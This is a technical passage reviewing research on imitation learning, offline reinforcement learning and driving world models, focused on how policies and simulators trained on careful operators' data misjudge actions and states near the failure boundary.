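One test of DAgger used a racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. More laps by the human expert did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were all much alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. Another test used Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck right against obstacles, where the expert had never been. The policy trained with DAgger learned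 to free itself, because its own mistakes had put those situations into the data.

DAgger supplies the near-failure states that the learner's own errors lead to. It leaves out dangers that the learner did not run into during training, such as a van that pulls out once in a thousand trips. The expert also has no good action to recommend in states beyond the failure boundary. And the learner must enter the dangerous states, which is harmless in a racing game that puts a fallen kart back on the track but not when a real car leaves the road.

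### Noise during the demonstration

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for collecting similar examples while leaving the expert in charge. It adds random noise to the expert's commands, so the expert has to correct for it and the log records the corrections. DART sets the size and direction of the noise to resemble the trained policy's errors, which it estimates by comparing the policy's actions with the expert's.

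In simulations of a walking humanoid, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by 5% during data collection, while the policies that DAgger ran during training earned over 80% less than the expert. Laskey and colleagues then asked four people to teach a real robot to reach a mustard bottle by pushing other items out of the way. Each method used 40 demonstrations per person. The robot succeeded in 49% of trials after plain cloning and 79% after DART. With DART at a higher noise setting, it succeeded in 72%, possibly because the extra noise made the task too hard for the people.

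Zhang and colleagues later explained why adding noise to the expert's actions works even in systems that are unstable without control. The noise and the policy's mistakes both enter the system through actions, so the noise spreads the data most in the directions in which the system amplifies mistakes. The data therefore doesn't need to vary in every direction, which persistent excitation would require. They prove that if the system and policies are smooth and the noise is not too large, the policy's error in use grows at most in proportion to the horizon H, instead of exponentially.

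The proof depends on how engineers collect the data. The log must record the action the expert intended, not the disturbed one the machine carried out. On HalfCheetah, training on the disturbed actions was catastrophic. Some runs should also be free of noise, because when there are many controls, random noise almost always pushes the system some distance off the expert's path. A log of only noisy runs may therefore contain almost nothing from the path itself.

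On HalfCheetah, a single round of data collection with noise in half the runs matched DAgger and DART, which both need repeated rounds. Stronger noise gave better results, up to about 0.4 on controls that range from −1 to 1. The noise was equally strong in every direction, which had worked badly for Laskey and colleagues. The amount of noise may explain the difference. On the humanoid, Laskey and colleagues used noise about 16 times as strong per joint as the highest level in the later experiment, and by design they included no noise-free runs.

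Noise adds recoveries from states close to the expert's usual path to the training data. More noise is needed to get nearer to the failure boundary, but it also causes more failures. On the humanoid, Zhang and colleagues limited the noise to a level at which falls had already cut the recorded steps to 80% of the maximum. If the noise is small, the data may not show where the boundary is. For example, if a driver brakes at 2.8 m/s² and noise varies this by up to 0.5, the log might show a grip limit of 3 m/s², but nobody could tell from it whether the limit was 4 or 8.

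### Sixty days of driving

Waymo ran the largest test of these ideas among the early driving systems. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 60 days of continuous expert driving, which they describe as 30 million examples. The network received a drawn map showing the road, traffic lights and other road users, so it did not have to interpret camera images, and it output a path for a separate controller to follow. Even so, with plain imitation the simulated car would get stuck behind parked vehicles or hit them.

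The drawn map made it easy to invent new situations. Bansal and colleagues took recorded paths, moved the car's position at the midpoint of each path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original endpoint. They rejected paths with impossibly sharp curves but kept ones that ran off the road or through other vehicles. They also added training penalties for leaving the road or overlapping with other road users. Without the invented paths, the collision penalty would soon have had little effect, because the expert data contained no collisions.

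They then compared five versions in simulation, with 20 variations of each scenario.

| Training | Passing a parked car | Returning to the lane from an off-centre start |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Hits it about half the time, sometimes gets stuck | Never recovers |
| Adds perturbed paths | Hits it about half the time | Recovers at lower speeds, less reliably at higher ones |
| Adds penalties as well | Hits it about half the time | Recovers at lower speeds, less reliably at higher ones |
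| Same, with half the weight on imitation | Hits it about half the time | Always recovers |
| Same, ignoring the expert's path in a random half of examples | Hits it 10% of the time | Always recovers |

Perturbed paths taught the network to return to its lane, but they didn't stop it from hitting parked cars. Some of these paths went through other vehicles, so a network that imitated them would learn to drive through them too. The best version avoided this by sometimes training on the penalties alone.

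All five versions handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane-following. On 10,000 examples of expert driving, the imitation-only version predicted the expert's path more accurately than the best version, even though it drove far worse. A test set recorded by careful drivers is missing the same situations as the training set, so it can rank the policies in the wrong order.

The perturbations supply positions and headings close to a collision or the road's edge, including some beyond it. They don't show how other drivers would react, or what the car can physically do at its limits, since the invented path is only a smooth curve. The remaining errors are consistent with this. The best version twice grazed the edge of the road as it tried to swerve around a slower car ahead, both times when the difference in speed was greatest. Some collisions with the parked car may have been unavoidable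 at the fastest approach speeds. Bansal and colleagues also used the best version to drive a real car, but expected that merging and rare situations would require exploration in simulation.

### Would a larger model recover?

These networks were small by current standards, and a large model with broad training might be able to steer back into its lane without a demonstration. The impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to learners that have only the expert's data. A pretrained model may have learned about the same kind of system from other robots, videos or text.

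Some results suggest that more capable policies help. Simchowitz and colleagues compared plain cloning with a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. The diffusion policy accumulated less error on their stable test system, and adding action chunking reduced the error further. They also cite work showing that errors need not grow with task length when actions are discrete, as when a language model chooses its next token. But their theorem for unstable systems also applies to diffusion policies if the expert's runs are the only data.

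More capacity mainly helps a model fit the states it has seen, and in several of these experiments the fit was already good. The artificial system's errors compounded even after near-perfect training, and ChauffeurNet's imitation-only version predicted expert paths better than the version that drove best. We can't infer from either result what a model with much broader training would do.

How often an imitating policy fails can depend heavily on its surroundings. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for wheeled robots to imitate successful runs from one simulated environment. The policy collided in 5% of trials there, 3% in a second environment and 31% in a third. Adding recorded crashes to the training data did not help by itself. An offline reinforcement-learning method collided in 12% of all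 trials when trained on successes alone and 15% when trained on both, a difference no larger than the variation in the results. A crash log shows what the robot did wrong but not what it should have done. Wang and colleagues reduced collisions by using the crashes only to estimate how bad a situation was, while the policy continued to imitate successes. Their policies were not large pretrained models either, so the study is weak evidence against the objection.

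If large models do recover better, the variety of their data may matter as much as the models' size. A dataset that pools thousands of demonstrators contains clumsy moments and different habits, so it has some of the spread that makes plain cloning work in theory. This variety should help most with small errors, which many people make and correct. It will help less near the failure boundary if all the demonstrators kept away from it. A direct test would start a large model near that boundary, or put a sudden hazard in front of it, and measure how often it recovers.

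## Why does offline reinforcement learning misjudge actions nobody took?

A cloned policy can only repeat what the operator did. Offline reinforcement learning also starts from a fixed dataset and cannot test actions, but it uses the recorded rewards to look for better actions than the operator's. To do that, it has to estimate the value of actions that the dataset does not contain. A careful operator leaves many actions untried, including the ones that would cross the failure boundary.

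### Values and the Bellman update

The reward is a numerical score for each step, such as the distance a robot covers minus a penalty if it falls. The value function Q(s,a) estimates the total reward the agent will receive if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Many algorithms learn Q through the Bellman update, which works on one recorded step at a time. Suppose the log shows that action a in state s earned a reward r and led to state s′. The update moves Q(s,a) towards

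r + γ · max Q(s′,a′),

where the maximum covers every action a′ available in s′. The state s′ is in the log, but most of the actions there may not be. For those actions, Q is whatever number the neural network happens to output after training on other actions.

### How the maximum selects overestimates

Suppose ten actions are available in some state. The operator always took the same one, which is worth 10, and the log contains enough examples to estimate its value exactly. The other nine are each worth 8. The learner has no data on them, so its estimates of their values have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2.

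These errors average zero, but the learner picks the action with the highest estimate. The largest of nine random draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of the nine actions' estimates averages about 11. In 79% of such states, at least one of the nine has a higher estimate than the operator's action. A policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate expects to earn about 11.1 on average but earns about 8.4, less than the 10 it would earn by copying the operator.

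The Bellman update then passes the error back to earlier states. If an earlier state offers a choice between this overvalued state and one correctly valued at 10.5, the learner will usually choose the overvalued state and earn less. Errors can also add up. If every state on a long route adds an overestimate of 1.1 and γ is 0.99, the total approaches 1.1/(1 − 0.99) = 110.

An agent that learns online would take the action that looks worth 11, receive 8, and lower its estimate. If outcomes are not random, it would need at most nine such trials to return to the operator's action. An offline learner never makes the trial, so nothing corrects its estimate. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) named this problem extrapolation error, meaning the error in a learned value estimate for actions or states that the dataset does not contain. The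 paper points out that overestimates can even be useful online, because they lead the agent to explore. Near a failure boundary, however, the trial that corrects the estimate may end in a crash.

The errors can also be systematic. In the braking example, suppose the reward is higher the sooner the car comes to rest at the obstacle. A car that travels at 15 m/s and starts braking d metres before the obstacle takes (50 + d)/15 seconds to cover the last 50 m. If careful drivers start braking between 40 and 50 m away, then in their logs braking one metre later always saves a fifteenth of a second. A straight line fits these logs perfectly, and it predicts that braking at 10 m would take 4 seconds, compared with 6 for braking at 40 m. But stopping in 10 m requires more than 11 m/s², and if the road allows only 8, the car hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s. The learner extended a true pattern past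 the failure boundary because the logs contained nothing to show where the pattern ends, and random error played no part.

### What ordinary algorithms did with expert data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested DDPG, a standard algorithm, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. In each test, one DDPG agent controlled the robot and another learned only from the resulting data.

| Dataset | How the data were collected | Result for the offline agent |
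|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | All 1 million steps of an agent's training, with strong random noise in its actions | Unstable value estimates and poor performance |
| Concurrent | Both agents trained side by side on identical data, but only one chose the actions | Much worse than the agent that chose the actions, in every trial |
| Imitation | 1 million steps by a fully trained expert | Value estimates diverged and the agent failed to learn |

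The concurrent test gives the clearest evidence about the cause because both agents used the same algorithm and data. The agent that chose the actions could learn when its estimates were too high. In the imitation test, the offline agent soon began choosing actions the expert never took, and the expert's data contained no evidence that they were bad.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) lists scores for another ordinary algorithm, soft actor-critic, on three simulated robots. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Soft actor-critic scored 30.5, 11.3 and 4.1 when trained on data from a random policy, but −1.9, 0.7 and −0.3 when trained on an expert's data. Cloning the same expert data gave scores of at least 107. Skilled demonstrations were worse training data for soft actor-critic than random movement, probably because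 random movement shows the results of many different actions.

### The overlap condition

An analyst can score a new policy π from a log only if the behaviour policy π_β, which generated the log, had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take in the states it visits. This overlap condition requires π_β(a|s) > 0 wherever π(a|s) > 0. If the behaviour policy had zero probability of taking an action, the log cannot be used to score a policy on that action, and better statistics cannot fill the gap. Analysts can reweight logged examples to make rare actions count for more, but Fujimoto and colleagues note that this cannot help with actions that never appear.

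They also prove that if the learner stores a separate number for each state and action, instead of using a neural network, Q-learning on a fixed dataset leaves every untried action at the value the programmer entered before training. A neural network replaces this arbitrary starting value with a guess based on similar actions. The guess may be good, but its accuracy depends on assumptions about similarity that cannot be tested with the log.

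Overlap can hold in theory and still be of little use. If a driver brakes harder than 6 m/s² once in 100,000 stops, the probability of such braking is above zero, but a log of 1,000 stops has a 99% chance of containing no examples of it.

### Pessimism

The usual remedy is pessimism, which means scoring unfamiliar actions low on purpose so that the learner stays near its data. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, does this by adding a penalty to the training objective. One common version chooses Q to minimise

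α · E[ log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) − Q(s,a_log) ] + ½ · E[ (Q(s,a_log) − target)² ],

where a_log is the logged action, the target is the right-hand side of the Bellman update, and E averages over the dataset. The second part is ordinary value learning. In the first part, log Σ exp is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it lowers whichever actions look best. Subtracting Q(s,a_log) raises the logged action to compensate. The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

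In the ten-action example, the penalty most strongly lowers the estimate for the unlogged action valued at 11. No data counteract the penalty there, so the estimate falls below 10. The squared term keeps the logged action's estimate close to 10, and the learner goes back to choosing that action. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that if α is large enough and the policy changes slowly during training, the policy's estimated value will not exceed its true value.

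On the expert data where soft actor-critic had failed, CQL scored 105, 110 and 154 on the three robots, compared with 107, 109 and 126 for cloning. Pessimism therefore prevented the collapse, but it clearly improved on cloning for only one robot. It helped much more when the data mixed expert and random behaviour. CQL then scored at least 91 on all three robots, while cloning scored at most about 10 because it copies the random actions too.

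CQL's penalty depends on how far an action is from the data, regardless of how close it is to the failure boundary. Suppose drivers always start braking at least 40 m before an obstacle. CQL would lower the value of braking at 38 m, which is harmless, and of braking at 10 m, which causes a crash. Too much pessimism can also make the learner give up good actions. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this problem by learning from several recorded steps at a time, which brings the estimates closer to the behaviour policy's true value. They prove that the resulting policy performs at least as well as the behaviour policy. If the behaviour policy was careful, this guarantee is useful for ordinary operation but adds no information about the failure boundary.

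Kumar, Zhou and colleagues also note that the learner only evaluates actions in logged states during training, so the penalty deals with unfamiliar actions but not with unfamiliar states, which the policy may still reach when deployed.

### When offline learning beats cloning on expert data

If pessimism keeps the learner close to the expert, what does it gain over copying? In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) worked out conditions for a gain in tasks with bounded total reward, such as those where the agent succeeds or fails once per attempt.

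When the data match the optimal policy exactly, the concentrability coefficient is 1. Every learner then has some task on which its expected loss is at least proportional to |S|H/N, where |S| is the number of states, H is the length of the task and N is the number of recorded steps. Behavioral cloning already achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. All of its loss comes from states missing from the dataset, and an offline reinforcement learner has no better information about those states. Neither method therefore has an advantage without further assumptions about the task.

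Offline reinforcement learning can do better than cloning the expert if the starting states change between data collection and use, or if the task has few critical states, where only a few actions are good enough. A robot crossing an open room can take many routes, but at a narrow doorway it has to steer precisely. The robot can learn from rewards that most routes across the room work, whereas cloning trains it to match the expert's exact route. The result requires the robot to spend no more than about one step per attempt in critical states.

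This condition may not hold near a failure boundary, where states are often critical because few of the available actions still avoid failure. Kumar, Hong and colleagues give an example that does not satisfy it: a walk along a cliff edge, where one wrong step at any point causes a fall. Their proof also assumes that the data contain every action in every state at least a minimum number of times, which is far from true of a careful operator's log.

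They get a stronger result for noisy data. If the dataset sufficiently covers the states and actions that matter to the optimal policy, the bound on the loss grows with the square root of H instead of H. They tested this on three multi-stage tasks for a simulated robot arm, with equal amounts of expert and noisy-expert data. The noisy data included failed attempts.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy-expert data |
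|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33% | 52% | 92% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17% | 50% | 90% |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 15% | 24% | 86% |

Changing the algorithm helped, but less than changing the data. The CQL scores on expert data also depended on careful tuning. Without it, CQL was no better than cloning on two of the three tasks. On four simulated robot-hand tasks with human demonstrations, tuned CQL and cloning performed about equally well, and both failed completely on one task.

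### The survival instinct

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) gives the best reason to expect safe behaviour from careful data. It argues that a pessimistic learner can stay safe without knowing where the failure boundary is. If unfamiliar outcomes always score badly, the learner will plan to stay within the data over the long term, which will keep it safe if the data contain only safe states.

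To test this, they trained agents on deliberately wrong rewards: zero everywhere, random numbers, or the true reward with its sign reversed. They also deleted the recorded falls from the data. On one Hopper dataset, the policy that collected the data lasted an average of 457 steps, and a policy trained to imitate it lasted 541. Agents trained with a pessimistic algorithm called ATAC lasted at least 997 of a possible 1,000 steps under all three wrong rewards, even though none of them encouraged staying upright.

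Li and colleagues attribute this to how people collect data. A recording usually stops when the robot falls, so long recordings tend to show good behaviour. A pessimistic learner avoids states where the recording soon ends, because it has no data on what follows. This could help with the robot trials in which a supervisor halts the machine just before a collision, because such a learner, unlike a clone, looks ahead and would avoid the states where those recordings stop.

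The learned policy will provably visit only safe states, with high probability, if the data cover only safe states and some safe policy can stay within the data. Many systems satisfy both conditions. For example, a controller that keeps a chemical reactor between 150 and 160 °C is safe even if nobody knows the runaway temperature.

The second condition fails when a disturbance puts the system in a state the data doesn't cover. Suppose a van pulls out in front of the car once in every thousand trips. A log of 1,000 trips has a 37% chance of containing no such event. If it contains none, the van's appearance puts the car outside the data whatever policy it follows. To stop in time, the car has to brake at least twice as hard as anyone in the log did. A learner trained to score unfamiliar actions low will probably give braking that hard a low score here too. Pessimism makes the car's own actions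 less likely to take it out of familiar states, but it can also discourage the unusual action needed to get back.

The experiments are also limited as evidence about careful operators. The policy behind the Hopper dataset fell often, so its recordings contain many states just short of a fall, even after Li and colleagues deleted the falls themselves. Those near-failure states let the learner tell where long recordings come from. On an expert Hopper dataset, where episodes averaged 973 steps, ATAC with zero reward lasted 997 steps and a clone lasted 998, so pessimism had nothing left to improve. CQL with zero reward lasted only 19 steps on the same data. Li and colleagues had tuned the algorithms for task score instead of survival, but the result shows that the protection depends heavily on the algorithm.

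They also tested safety more directly on 16 navigation datasets for simulated robots, after removing every step that broke a safety rule. ATAC stayed within the safety penalty limit on nine datasets, and a similar algorithm, PSPI, did so on six. Both exceeded it on all four tasks that involved driving in a circle, by factors of 2.4 to 6. The limit was generous, since a run could build up a total penalty of about 34 and still count as safe. Both algorithms performed comparably to specialised safety methods trained on the full data, including the violations.

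### Writing down the missing violations

Xue and colleagues study the harder case in which the learner must avoid nearly all violations but has hardly any examples of them. In their method, PROCO, a language model writes a program that marks unsafe states (the cost function), and a learned dynamics model simulates the missing violations.

The language model receives descriptions of the task, the sensor readings and the constraint, along with an instruction to be somewhat stricter than the constraint requires. Xue and colleagues then check the program against two sets of data. It must flag all 100 real unsafe samples, and it should flag 10% to 30% of the safe data, so that states close to a violation count as unsafe. If the program fails, the language model gets the results and tries again, up to ten times.

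Under the written rule for one task, a robot within 0.3 m of a hazard was unsafe. The first program used roughly that distance and flagged only 2% of the safe data. The second used 0.6 m and flagged 40%. Xue and colleagues accepted a third version that used 0.45 m. The safety margin therefore came from a target percentage and had no direct connection to how quickly the robot can stop.

PROCO trains several dynamics models on the safe data and keeps the best five. Starting from logged states, it takes the current policy's action, adds noise, and predicts one step ahead. It keeps the predictions that contain a violation, and counts a state as unsafe if any of the five models predicts one. Working backwards from these violations, a second value function estimates the worst violation that will follow each state even if the agent acts as safely as it can. A high value marks a state as probably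 unrecoverable. The policy trains only on the original data, and these values steer it away from unsafe states.

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing methods for learning safe policies offline. They used 17 simulated tasks. In 12, a robot navigates around hazards, and in the other five it has to move without exceeding a speed limit. They scaled costs so that the highest safe total, about 10 per run, equals 1.

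| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |

Without PROCO, these methods often broke the rules, even though their training data contained no violations. This seems to conflict with the claim that offline learning is safe when its data are safe. The different limits explain part of the disagreement. On the same scale, even the lowest total cost that Li and colleagues report is about 17, which would exceed a limit of 10. However, they chose their settings for the highest reward under the looser limit, so their algorithms might have done better if tuned for the stricter one. The algorithms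 also differed.

PROCO improved safety but greatly reduced reward. With FISOR, it cut the average reward by almost three quarters, and in several navigation tasks the reward was close to zero. Some of these policies may be safe largely because they do little of the task. In two of the speed-limit tasks, though, the robots earned about half the available reward with no violations.

The written constraint accounts for much of the effect. When Xue and colleagues removed the dynamics model and used the cost function only to relabel the logged data, the average cost was 1.27, far below FISOR's 10.70. Adding the dynamics model lowered it to 0.60.

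The 100 unsafe samples also mattered because they revealed a mismatch that safe data could not have. In a task with a walking robot, the sensors recorded speed only at the end of each step, so the robot could exceed the limit mid-step without it being recorded. A program with a 5% safety margin caught 98 of the 100 unsafe samples, and the language model had to widen the margin to 15%. Without any checking against data, the average cost rose to 1.45. A team with no recorded failures would lose at least part of this check.

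### Is a dynamics model from safe data accurate near failure?

PROCO relies on the dynamics model where the data are thinnest. Xue and colleagues reduce the risk by predicting only one step ahead and by marking states near a violation as unsafe, so that one step is often enough to reach an unsafe state. In their experiments, predicting two steps ahead raised the average cost from 0.60 to 0.87, and predicting five steps ahead raised it to 4.41. Almost all of the increase came from the navigation tasks, where the robots' surroundings are harder to predict. Longer predictions did little harm in the speed-limit tasks.

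PROCO worked well within one step. Xue and colleagues compared its classifications with those of a version of FISOR trained on many real violations. PROCO almost never classified a state as safe when that version classified it as unsafe.

Both results come from conditions that favour the dynamics model. Xue and colleagues made their safe datasets by deleting violations from recordings of agents that broke the rules to varying degrees. The states just before a violation could stay in the data, so the model had examples from near the boundary. A careful operator would have left few or none. In the speed-limit tasks, the rules also set the boundary, and a robot moving slightly above the limit obeys the same physics as one moving slightly below it. A model trained on slower movement therefore has a good chance of remaining accurate above the limit. At other boundaries the behaviour itself changes,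 as when a tyre starts to slide.

If PROCO were applied to the logs of careful braking, a language model could easily write a program that marks contact with the van as unsafe. But the dynamics models would be trained only on gentle stops, in which the car slowed exactly as hard as the driver asked. All five might predict that a request for 7 m/s² produces 7 m/s², so the car stops about 4 m short of the van. On a road that allows only 4 m/s², the car would hit the van. Using the worst of the five predictions would not help, because models trained on the same gentle stops can all make the same mistake.

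## Do world models trained on safe driving predict crashes?

PROCO's learned dynamics model predicted one step of a simulated robot's movement. Driving companies and researchers now build much larger models, called world models. A world model learns to predict what will follow from a given situation and action, and a driving world model shows its prediction as video. If it learned from careful drivers, it may be wrong about danger in the same way as a dynamics model fitted to gentle stops, and the realistic video makes the error harder to notice.

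### From a camera frame and a path to a video

A driving world model takes a camera frame and a planned path, usually a short list of the car's future positions. It outputs a video of what the camera would see if the car followed that path. Many of these models work by diffusion, the method that diffusion policies use to generate actions. During training, engineers add noise to a compressed recording z, and the network learns to output a clean version ẑ by minimising

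E[ λ · ‖ẑ − z‖² ],

where λ depends on the amount of noise. In use, the frame and the path guide the removal of noise.

A world model is trained to predict what the camera recorded next. If every recording of a car closing on a stopped van ends without a collision, predicting a safe ending fits the data best.

Engineers use world models both to choose actions and to test driving policies. To choose an action, the car's software proposes several paths, the world model generates a video for each, and a scoring rule picks the path with the best video. To test a policy, engineers run it on generated video instead of on the road. The policy sees a frame and picks a path, the world model generates the next frames, and the loop repeats. Both uses work only if the video shows a crash whenever the path would cause one.

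### A hundred scenes that ended in a collision

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tests whether world models trained on safe driving predict crashes. Survivorship bias is the error of learning only from cases that came through safely. Driving logs have this bias because the people recording them resolve most conflicts before they become crashes, much as the clinicians in the hospital data rescued the sickest patients.

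The researchers took 100 scenes from MM-AU, a collection of accident videos filmed from inside cars. In every scene, the car with the camera was in a collision. They started predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Each model received the frame at each starting point and the car's actual path, but no information about how other road users would move. People then watched each 25-frame video and labelled it as showing a collision or not, without knowing which model had produced it.

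Two of the models, Vista and GEM, were published research models. The third was the researchers' own "neutral world model", which they trained on 7,700 clips of routine driving and 7,939 clips from accident videos, 6,194 of which show a crash. They repeated the clips with turns to balance the dataset, after which crashes made up 41% of the training examples. Since most of each image is background, they also gave extra weight to the regions containing other road users.

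Half a second before the collision, Vista predicted it in 9% of scenes, GEM in 12% and the neutral model in 86%. Vista and GEM also missed most of the collisions when their predictions started earlier.

On a road that allows braking at 8 m/s², a car approaching a stationary obstacle at more than 8 m/s cannot avoid hitting it by braking if only half a second remains before impact. Many of these scenes had therefore probably crossed the failure boundary already, and Vista and GEM were generating escapes that no driver could have made.

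### How the crash disappears

The researchers sorted the collision-free videos by what prevented the crash. For both Vista and GEM, the most common reason was that the camera car left the path it was supposed to follow, for example by slowing down. In other videos the gap stopped closing, either because the other vehicle matched the car's speed or because the scene froze or degraded. These two patterns accounted for nearly two thirds of all the scenes. In the remaining videos, the other road user changed speed or direction, or vanished.

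In one scene, a van crosses in front of the car and the two collide. The van vanished in Vista's video, and the car stopped in GEM's. In another scene, the car runs into the back of the vehicle ahead. That vehicle kept pace with the car in Vista's video and accelerated away in GEM's.

The engineer wants to know what happens if the camera car keeps going. When the car leaves its path and brakes, as careful drivers did at that point, the video shows the result of braking instead.

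### False alarms

A model trained on thousands of crashes might predict them everywhere, so the models were tested on 50 safe clips from MM-AU, which look like the accident footage, and 100 clips from nuScenes, a dataset of routine driving. The neutral model predicted a collision in 8% of the MM-AU clips, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. No model exceeded 1% on nuScenes. The neutral model's predictions therefore depended on more than how the footage looked.

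Eight percent of 50 clips is only four, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. How much false alarms matter depends on how the model is used. If it is used to choose between two paths, a false alarm may cause some unnecessary braking. If engineers are counting predicted crashes to estimate how safe a policy is, false alarms could far outnumber real collisions. For example, if one clip in 10,000 really leads to a collision, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 100 false collisions for each real one.

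The safe MM-AU clips were also fairly easy, because they came from the earliest part of each video, before anything unusual happened. A model that predicted a collision at every sign of conflict could do well on both the crash scenes and these clips. Near misses would be a harder test, since they look dangerous but end safely.

### Choosing between two paths

The researchers then used the generated videos to choose between two paths for the car. They scored each path with

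R = S · (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12,

where T rewards keeping clear of other road users, P rewards appropriate progress and C rewards smooth driving, each on a scale from 0 to 1. S is 1 if the car never comes within half a metre of another road user in the video. Otherwise it is t/8, where t is the number of seconds before that happens. A predicted collision after one second therefore removes seven eighths of the score. If the collision is missing from the video, the path loses nothing.

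In 200 scenes from the driving benchmark NAVSIM, two driving policies each proposed a path, and only one of the two paths was good. The paths chosen using Vista had an average driving score of 0.637, and those chosen using the neutral model averaged 0.783. Always choosing the better path would have given 0.959. Since the bad paths all scored below 0.2, these averages imply that the choice was right in roughly six scenes out of ten with Vista and roughly eight with the neutral model, compared with five for random guessing.

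The researchers also drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart, in six trials with ten selected frames each. Neither model had trained on footage from this van. Before the dummy moved, the right choice was to keep driving. Vista's videos led to that choice in every frame and the neutral model's in 90%. Once the dummy was crossing, the right choice was to brake. Vista's videos led to braking in 30% of frames and the neutral model's in all of them. In one of these frames, continuing scored 0.06 and braking 0.98 with the neutral model's videos. With Vista's, continuing scored 0.75 and braking 0.59.

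All three of the neutral model's mistakes were early braking in the last frame before the dummy moved. But 60 frames from six similar trials are much weaker evidence than 60 separate encounters. The van was also travelling at only about 2 to 4 m/s. At 4 m/s, it needs one metre to stop if the road allows braking at 8 m/s², and two metres with half that grip. The trials tested whether the model recognised a conflict at speeds where the failure boundary lay very close to the dummy.

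### Did the accident videos make the difference?

The gap between 9% and 86% is too large to be chance, but the accident videos may not explain all of it. Vista dates from 2024 and GEM from 2025, and both differ from the neutral model in other ways besides training data. A version of the neutral model trained without accident videos would have isolated their effect, but the study didn't include one. The test scenes also came from the same collection as the training crashes, although from different videos.

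The recorded path may also have revealed the crash. Each model received the car's positions at frames 5, 10, 15 and 20. The frames seem to be about a sixth of a second apart, so when the prediction started 0.5 seconds before impact, all four positions would have come after the impact. A model trained on thousands of crashes could have recognized a sudden stop in the path as a sign of one, although the researchers smoothed the paths, which would blur such signs. The NAVSIM and dummy tests avoid this problem because their dangerous paths were only proposals.

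In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) compared the same world model trained with and without added failures. They trained the model on 4 million clips of internet driving video, 85,000 clips from NAVSIM and 88,000 from CARLA, a driving simulator. About half of the CARLA clips show hazardous driving. In these clips, a competent program drives for one second, then another takes over for four seconds and turns at random, forces a lane change, or accelerates into the vehicle ahead with the brakes disabled.

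The ReSim paper measured how far the car in each generated video strayed from its given path, using 540 ordinary driving samples from a dataset the model had not seen. The average error was 1.89 for Vista, 1.18 for ReSim without the CARLA clips and 0.86 with them. Real video scores 0.58 rather than zero because the method of recovering a path from video is imperfect. For hazardous paths, 15 people compared the videos, and ReSim's won the most votes for both realism and following the path.

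ReSim also chose between paths in 300 NAVSIM scenes where one of two policies failed. The table puts both studies on the same scale, but their scenes and policies differ, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

| Basis for choosing a path | Neutral model study | ReSim study |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 0.637 | 0.592 |
| New model without added failures | Not tested | 0.697 |
| New model with added failures | 0.783 | 0.741 |
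| Always the better path | 0.959 | 0.942 |

The simulated clips raised ReSim's score by 0.044, but ReSim scored 0.105 higher than Vista even without them. Other improvements therefore mattered more than the clips here, and the same may be true of the neutral model. However, this comparison leaves out part of the benefit of simulated failures, because the system that scored the videos for both versions of ReSim had itself learned from CARLA crashes. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often ReSim predicts real collisions.

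Robot studies isolate the effect of failure data more clearly. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) describes a world model for testing surgical robot policies. When the model was fine-tuned only on successful attempts, its estimated success rates had an average bias of 0.325. Adding failed attempts cut this to 0.140. A measure of how well the model ranked the policies barely changed, so a simulator can rank policies fairly well while greatly misestimating how often they fail.

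The kind of failure in the training data also matters. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, took successful robot demonstrations, altered the later actions by varying amounts, and ran each altered version, which produced successes and failures from the same starting situation. On 484 failures held out from training, a model fine-tuned only on the official data predicted success 80% of the time. Four models that also trained on the altered demonstrations did so 30% to 43% of the time. Models trained on these failures separated good actions from bad far better than models trained on the same amount of data from an ordinary collection of failed attempts.

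However, there is some evidence that a model can extend what it has learned to small departures from success. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) presents a robot world model that was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations yet still generated realistic failures, such as missed grasps and arms that stopped short of the target. But these are selected examples, so they don't show how often the model predicts failure when failure would really occur.

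### What industrial developers say

Waymo (2026) similarly says in *The Waymo World Model* that most driving simulation models learn from limited experience because they train only on the developer's own road data. Waymo built its model on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. The company says this lets it simulate "exceedingly rare events", such as a tornado, an elephant and a wrong-way truck blocking the road.

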